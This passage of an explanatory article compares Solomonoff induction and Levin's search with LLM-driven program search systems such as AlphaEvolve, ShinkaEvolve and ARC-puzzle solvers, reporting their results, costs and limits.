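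The third test, the most direct of them, scored how a model's loss rises with the length of the program behind a sequence, on a scale where 0 matches the weighted mixture and 1 matches the counting method. The scores moved in opposite directions in two model families. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest, as would be expected if larger models weighed programs more. In the gemma-4 family, it rose from 0.70 to 1.63.

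Neither trend is reliable. When the researchers put a space after each digit, the score of one gemma-4 model changed from 2.47 to −1.74. The scores also tended to follow the probability a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, which reached 83% for one model. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish an effect of size. In the two model families where they could make the comparison, later training to follow instructions or to reason hardly changed the scores.

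These tests rule out only the particular mixture the researchers built, so the models may still weigh programs of some other kind.

### An observation that would separate the two accounts

Zenil and colleagues propose a stronger test that compares sequences with similar ordinary statistics but generated by programs of different lengths. One suitable sequence starts with 20 random bits. Each later bit is 1 if the bits 17 and 20 places back differ, and 0 if they are the same. The sequence repeats every 1,048,575 bits, and within that cycle almost all blocks of the same length, up to 20 bits, appear equally often. A method that predicts the next bit by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last 19 or fewer bits therefore does no better than it would on coin tosses.

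A learner that weighs programs would find the rule quickly, because there are only 190 ways to choose two of the last 20 places. After the first 20 bits, each new bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so 15 more bits are almost always enough to identify the rule. The learner's predictions would then be nearly perfect, while its loss on real coin tosses would stay at about one bit per symbol.

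One such sequence wouldn't be enough evidence, because a network could have learned a special method for this kind of rule. The test needs many unrelated kinds of program that were rare or absent in training, and the researchers would have to choose the programming language for measuring program length in advance. If a model's total loss before it began predicting correctly rose with program length across all of these kinds, the result would be hard to explain without some weighing of programs. If the model began predicting correctly only when a sequence contained repeated blocks or uneven counts, statistical matching would be the better explanation.

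Ambiguous sequences would provide a second check. After 0110, a model that weighs programs should give "repeat 011" four times the weight of "repeat 0110", and for other pairs the ratio should change predictably with the difference in length. Equal weighting or a preference for familiar patterns would give different ratios.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the rule with two earlier bits is a form of parity, which transformers often struggle to learn. A model that failed might still weigh simpler programs. The test has to use the probabilities a model gives before it writes any reasoning. A model with a Python tool could try all 190 rules, but the search would then happen in the code it runs, not in its next-token prediction.

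## Systems that write, run and select programs

Some systems literally search over programs. A language model writes candidate programs, an interpreter runs them, a score determines which to keep, and the loop repeats. Because the candidates are ordinary code, researchers can observe the search directly instead of inferring it from a network's predictions.

Suppose the task is to find a rule that turns 2 into 5, 3 into 10 and 5 into 26. In the first round, the model proposes 5n − 5. The interpreter runs this program and gets 5, 10 and 20, which matches two of the three pairs. The software puts the program into the next prompt, along with its score and the pair it got wrong. The model then proposes n² + 1, which fits all three.

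A program that returns n² + 1 for numbers up to 5 and 0 for anything larger would also fit, but a fourth pair that the model hasn't seen, such as 7 and 50, rules it out.

### Levin's search

Without a language model, the candidates could come from a list of all programs. Running them one after another fails because the search gets stuck at the first program that never stops. In 1973 Leonid Levin solved this by dividing the running time among the programs, giving each program of l bits a share of 2^−l.

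Levin's search works in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of length l ≤ k bits for 2^(k−l) steps and checks any output. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps first gets enough time in round 20, which allows it 2^10 = 1,024 steps. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps, so the first 20 rounds take at most about two million. In general, the search finds a program of length l and running time t within about 2^l · t steps, ignoring a constant factor and the time spent checking outputs.

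For any given problem-solving method, Levin's search is slower than that method by at most a constant factor, regardless of the problem's size. But the factor doubles with each bit added to the length of the program that implements the method, so it is usually enormous.

### What a learned prior changes

A search can divide its running time among programs according to a model's probabilities instead of their lengths. If the model gives the right program probability m and that program runs for t steps, the search takes about t/m steps. For a 40-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, Levin's search takes about 2^40 × 1,000, or 10^15 steps. If a language model gives the same program a probability of one in a thousand, the search takes about 1,000 × 1,000, or 10^6 steps.

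This leaves out the computation needed to run the model. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token, so a thousand proposals of ten tokens each take about 2 × 10^15 operations, which cancels the saving. But a 40-bit program is only as long as five characters of ordinary text. For an 80-bit program, blind search would take about 10^27 steps, while the model would need hardly any more computation than before if it still proposed the program once in a thousand attempts.

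Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this approach on rules that short programs can compute. Trying every program in order of length needs few examples. If a 20-symbol program written in a ten-symbol alphabet computes the rule, then with 95% confidence the first program that fits 1,000 examples is wrong on at most about 6% of new inputs. But there are about 10^20 programs to try.

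One system asks a language model for candidate programs, runs each one, and keeps the program with the fewest errors on examples held back for testing. From 200 labelled examples, it often recovered the exact rule, including versions of parity, and its programs worked on much longer inputs. Transformers trained on the same tasks often fitted the examples but failed on longer inputs.

In one run, the model had to write a program that recognises prime numbers. It first tried simple properties of the digits, such as whether the number was even, and then remainders after division by small numbers. It finally wrote the Miller–Rabin test, a standard primality test, which matched every label. The model reached the answer quickly because it had already learned a published algorithm. It could be far less likely to write the right program for a rule unlike anything in human code.

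### Why time is the measure

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2026) extends Levin's theory from programs to agents that generate text at random. It uses a solution's "proper time" to measure how hard the solution is to find. Proper time is the number of steps divided by the probability that the agent takes them.

Suppose an agent has to find a 20-bit password by brute force. Trying every possibility takes about a million attempts. An agent that guesses the first ten bits at random and then tries every ending needs only 1,024 attempts, but its guess is right once in 1,024 times. Its proper time, which is the number of attempts divided by the chance of success, is still about a million, the same as for trying every password.

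Experience speeds up the search by making the right solution more probable. Each bit it removes from the solution's description halves the search time, so a hint that supplies ten useful bits makes the search about 1,024 times faster. Achille and Soatto summarise this as "information is speed". Training data can contribute at most the number of bits they share with the solution.

They conclude that accuracy is the wrong measure of learning when an agent can check its answers, because with unlimited time it can solve every solvable problem of this kind by brute force, even if it has learned nothing. They call a system that succeeds this way a "savant" and recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation. This is a good reason to report time or computation next to scores, though a user who urgently needs one proof may reasonably care only whether the system finds it.

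Their theory also implies that if tasks came from Solomonoff's prior, past solutions would give an ideal solver almost no help with new ones, because the prior takes only a few lines to define. This is compatible with the gains that Grau-Moya and colleagues found from training on random programs, since an untrained network doesn't start with the prior and can still learn it.

The results assume a checker that recognises a correct solution. Three input-output pairs aren't enough for such a checker, because a program can pass all three and fail on a fourth. Achille and Soatto leave aside problems where the agent must also learn what counts as correct, which Solomonoff induction addresses.

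### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) traces its work on such systems to FunSearch, which it introduced in 2023. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model, to alter programs, and kept the better ones. Its best-known result, found in only 4 of 140 runs, was a large cap set, a collection of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line.

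FunSearch could evolve a single function of up to about 20 lines and used millions of samples from its model. Its successor can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve*. A user supplies a starting program and a function that scores candidates. One cycle then has five steps:

1. The software picks a program from a database, along with some others as inspiration.
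2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores.
3. A language model writes changes to the chosen program.
4. The scoring function runs the new version.
5. The software stores the new version and its score in the database.

The first version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The program being developed can construct a solution directly, or it can be a search algorithm that looks for one.

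AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes seven multiplications for 2×2 matrices, so applying it recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available on the company's cloud service.

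People still do much of the work by defining the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An incomplete score can reward a program that exploits a gap in the goal's definition.

### How much the search contributes

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared code evolution with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is not open source, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

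One method repeatedly asked a model for complete programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second method also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, although it used scores only to choose the best program at the end.

The definition of the problem mattered more than the method. On one problem, where lower values are better, all the methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers expanded the search to a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with an expert's advice, but in only one of three with minimal advice.

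The simple methods didn't always match AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably used a larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this doesn't show that its search procedure was better.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems, each run lasting 100 iterations. The chain of changes from the starting program to the best one was short, typically six steps in mathematics and four in competitive programming. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same chain.

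They also took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only the numbers in them. After 24 evaluations, 13 of 15 such programs matched or beat the final result of the whole run. This suggests that the language model often finds a useful structure early, and that much of the later search adjusts constants, which another method could do with less computation.

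*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how strong the simple methods are, since they don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area. It still favours a simple design, in which the model stays fixed and only the current program changes. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that keeps one champion program and makes one model call per iteration. The script set ten records for packing circles, for $28 in total.

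*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system with several separate populations of programs, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine problems. *SeaEvo* (2026) stores and develops written strategies as well as programs, because a program and its score don't show which idea was being tested.

### Solvers for the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to produce the right output for a new input grid. A solver that writes programs can score each one by running it on the example pairs, but a program that fits all of them can still be wrong on the new grid.

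ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several such solvers with their costs. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original set.

| Solver | Method | Puzzles | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, June 2024 | Thousands of candidate programs per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 43.0% | $40,000 |
| Jeremy Berman, December 2024 | Evolves Python programs | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | $2,900 |
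| Eric Pang, September 2025 | Evolves a growing library of Python programs | ARC-AGI-2 | 26.0% | $476 |
| Jeremy Berman, September 2025 | Evolves instructions in English | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4% | $3,648 |

Pang's library resembles what Achille and Soatto recommend. Once a useful piece of code has a name, later programs that use it are shorter and easier to find. The SOAR system goes further by training its language model on the results of its own searches. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved open models' performance on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%.

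A loop built by the company Poetiq repeatedly improves and checks a model's answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. The model alone had more success per unit of computation.

Some successful systems adjust a network's weights on each puzzle instead of writing programs. The winning entry in the 2025 competition did this and scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 with a tiny network that starts from random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time. It uses gradient descent to look for the shortest description of the puzzle, in line with Solomonoff's preference for simplicity, without listing any programs.

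### Agents that write a model of a game

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with a person. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes its theory of each game as a Python program. The agent replays its past actions in the program, compares every predicted screen with the recorded one, and revises the program when they differ. It repeatedly replaces special cases with general rules, as a rough substitute for preferring short programs. It also tests plans in the program before using them in the game. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

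A follow-up by Rodionov, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), tested which of these parts helped. In the simplest version, the agent only had to keep a written description of the game, though it could run short scripts. The other versions added a program, then prompts to simplify it, then exact checks against past play.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program added | Simplification added | Checks added |
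|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

A program alone didn't reliably help, and both GPT-5.5 settings did worse with it than with only a description. The version with checks always came first, sometimes narrowly, but used far more computation. It also included ready-made templates, so the checks may not explain all of its advantage. Each setting played each game only once, so small differences are unreliable.

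With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with checks completed every public level and scored about 99%. At the highest effort, the version with only a description also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. By the end of July 2026, three agents on the leaderboard had scored between 99% and 100% on these games. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so these scores are weaker evidence of how well agents would do on unfamiliar games.

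### Ranking hypotheses by simplicity and fit

All these systems end up acting on one program or one description at a time. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) combined several hypotheses instead. They had GPT-4 write possible rules in English for puzzles from Mini-ARC, which uses 5×5 grids. Each rule's weight was its simplicity multiplied by the share of cells it got right on the examples. Simplicity fell linearly from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest. They then combined the rules' predictions for each cell of the new grid in a weighted vote on its colour.

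The researchers compared this with Bayesian model averaging, which here ignored length and weighted each rule by how probable it made the examples.

| Puzzle | Number of rules | Simplicity and fit | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting columns | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Moving a shape to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Shifting columns | 20 | 60% | 64% |

These are percentages of correct cells. Each grid has 25 cells, so the first difference is four cells and the last is one. ARC scoring usually counts only completely correct grids, so both methods would have failed both versions of the column puzzle. Three trials can't show which weighting is better. However, the simplicity method was less confident when the rules disagreed, which was appropriate because none of the rules was fully right.

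The weights also differ greatly from Solomonoff's, which halve with each extra bit and fall to zero for a program that contradicts the data. In this method, a short rule that gets 12% of the cells wrong loses only 12% of its weight. The longest rule gets almost no weight, however well it fits. Voting cell by cell can also produce a grid that none of the rules predicted. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't universal and that no weighting can recover a rule GPT-4 never proposed.

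### Whether a chain of thought is a program

Chollet and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is a natural-language program that transforms one internal state of the model into another. On this view, a reasoning model also searches over programs, improving its own by exploring alternatives and checking them, as the ARC solvers do with code. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons longer, used 138,000.

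The best evidence for this reading is that models, in their written reasoning, often propose a rule, reject it because it conflicts with an example and try another. Berman's second solver also shows that English instructions can serve as the programs in an explicit search. It scored slightly higher than Pang's Python system but cost over seven times as much, so the comparison doesn't show that English is the better language.

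Achille and Soatto argue that the reasoning a model writes out is not a program. The text of a calculation such as "1 + 5 − 74 + 120 = 52" contains both the instruction and its result, whereas a program contains only instructions. They say the text is also not a record of a fixed program running, because the model chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. They also cite work in which models reached correct answers after writing only dots, so the visible words need not describe the computation.

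A program can also run again on a new input. The rule "move every shape to the centre" can be reused this way, but 138,000 tokens of reasoning about one grid generally can't. Such a text may contain several short programs, along with failed attempts and checks, in which case its length reflects how much the model searched rather than the length of its final program. Chollet's reading is therefore reasonable for the rules that a model states and tests, but only a loose analogy for the whole chain of thought.

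Chollet and colleagues also report a limit on this kind of search. They find that reasoning models do well where their training covered the relevant knowledge and the answers can be checked, and they think human reasoning depends less on knowledge. In Levin's terms, the models search quickly among programs that their training makes probable, but may take impractically long to reach others.

### Differences from Solomonoff induction

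Scoring or weighting can select the right program only if it is among the candidates. Solomonoff induction includes every program, about a trillion of which are exactly 40 bits long. AlphaEvolve considers thousands of programs, and Barber and colleagues used at most 20 rules.

The model draws candidates from a prior it learned largely from human code and text. Ebtekar and colleagues would count this as an advantage, since they measure a program's length relative to what the observer already knows. But Solomonoff's prior guarantees a 40-bit program a weight of at least 2^−40, and a language model has no such guarantee. If the model gave the program a probability of 2^−100, the search would take 2^60 times as many steps as Levin's. Spending half the time on Levin's search would restore the guarantee and at most double the search time, but blind search is too slow for this to help with programs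 of ordinary length.

The scores rarely reward short programs either. AlphaEvolve can include simplicity in its score if the user asks, and Rodionov's agent simplifies its code when told to. In the mathematics runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program typically grew by about a third.

Most of these systems select one program, while Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of every program that fits. This doesn't matter for matrix multiplication, because a method that uses 48 multiplications is correct even if other programs also work. AlphaEvolve is therefore much closer to Levin's search than to Solomonoff induction. With ARC puzzles, two programs can fit every example and disagree about the new grid. The rules allow two answers per grid, so a solver can submit both, but if a third program fits and gives a different answer, the solver has to leave one out.
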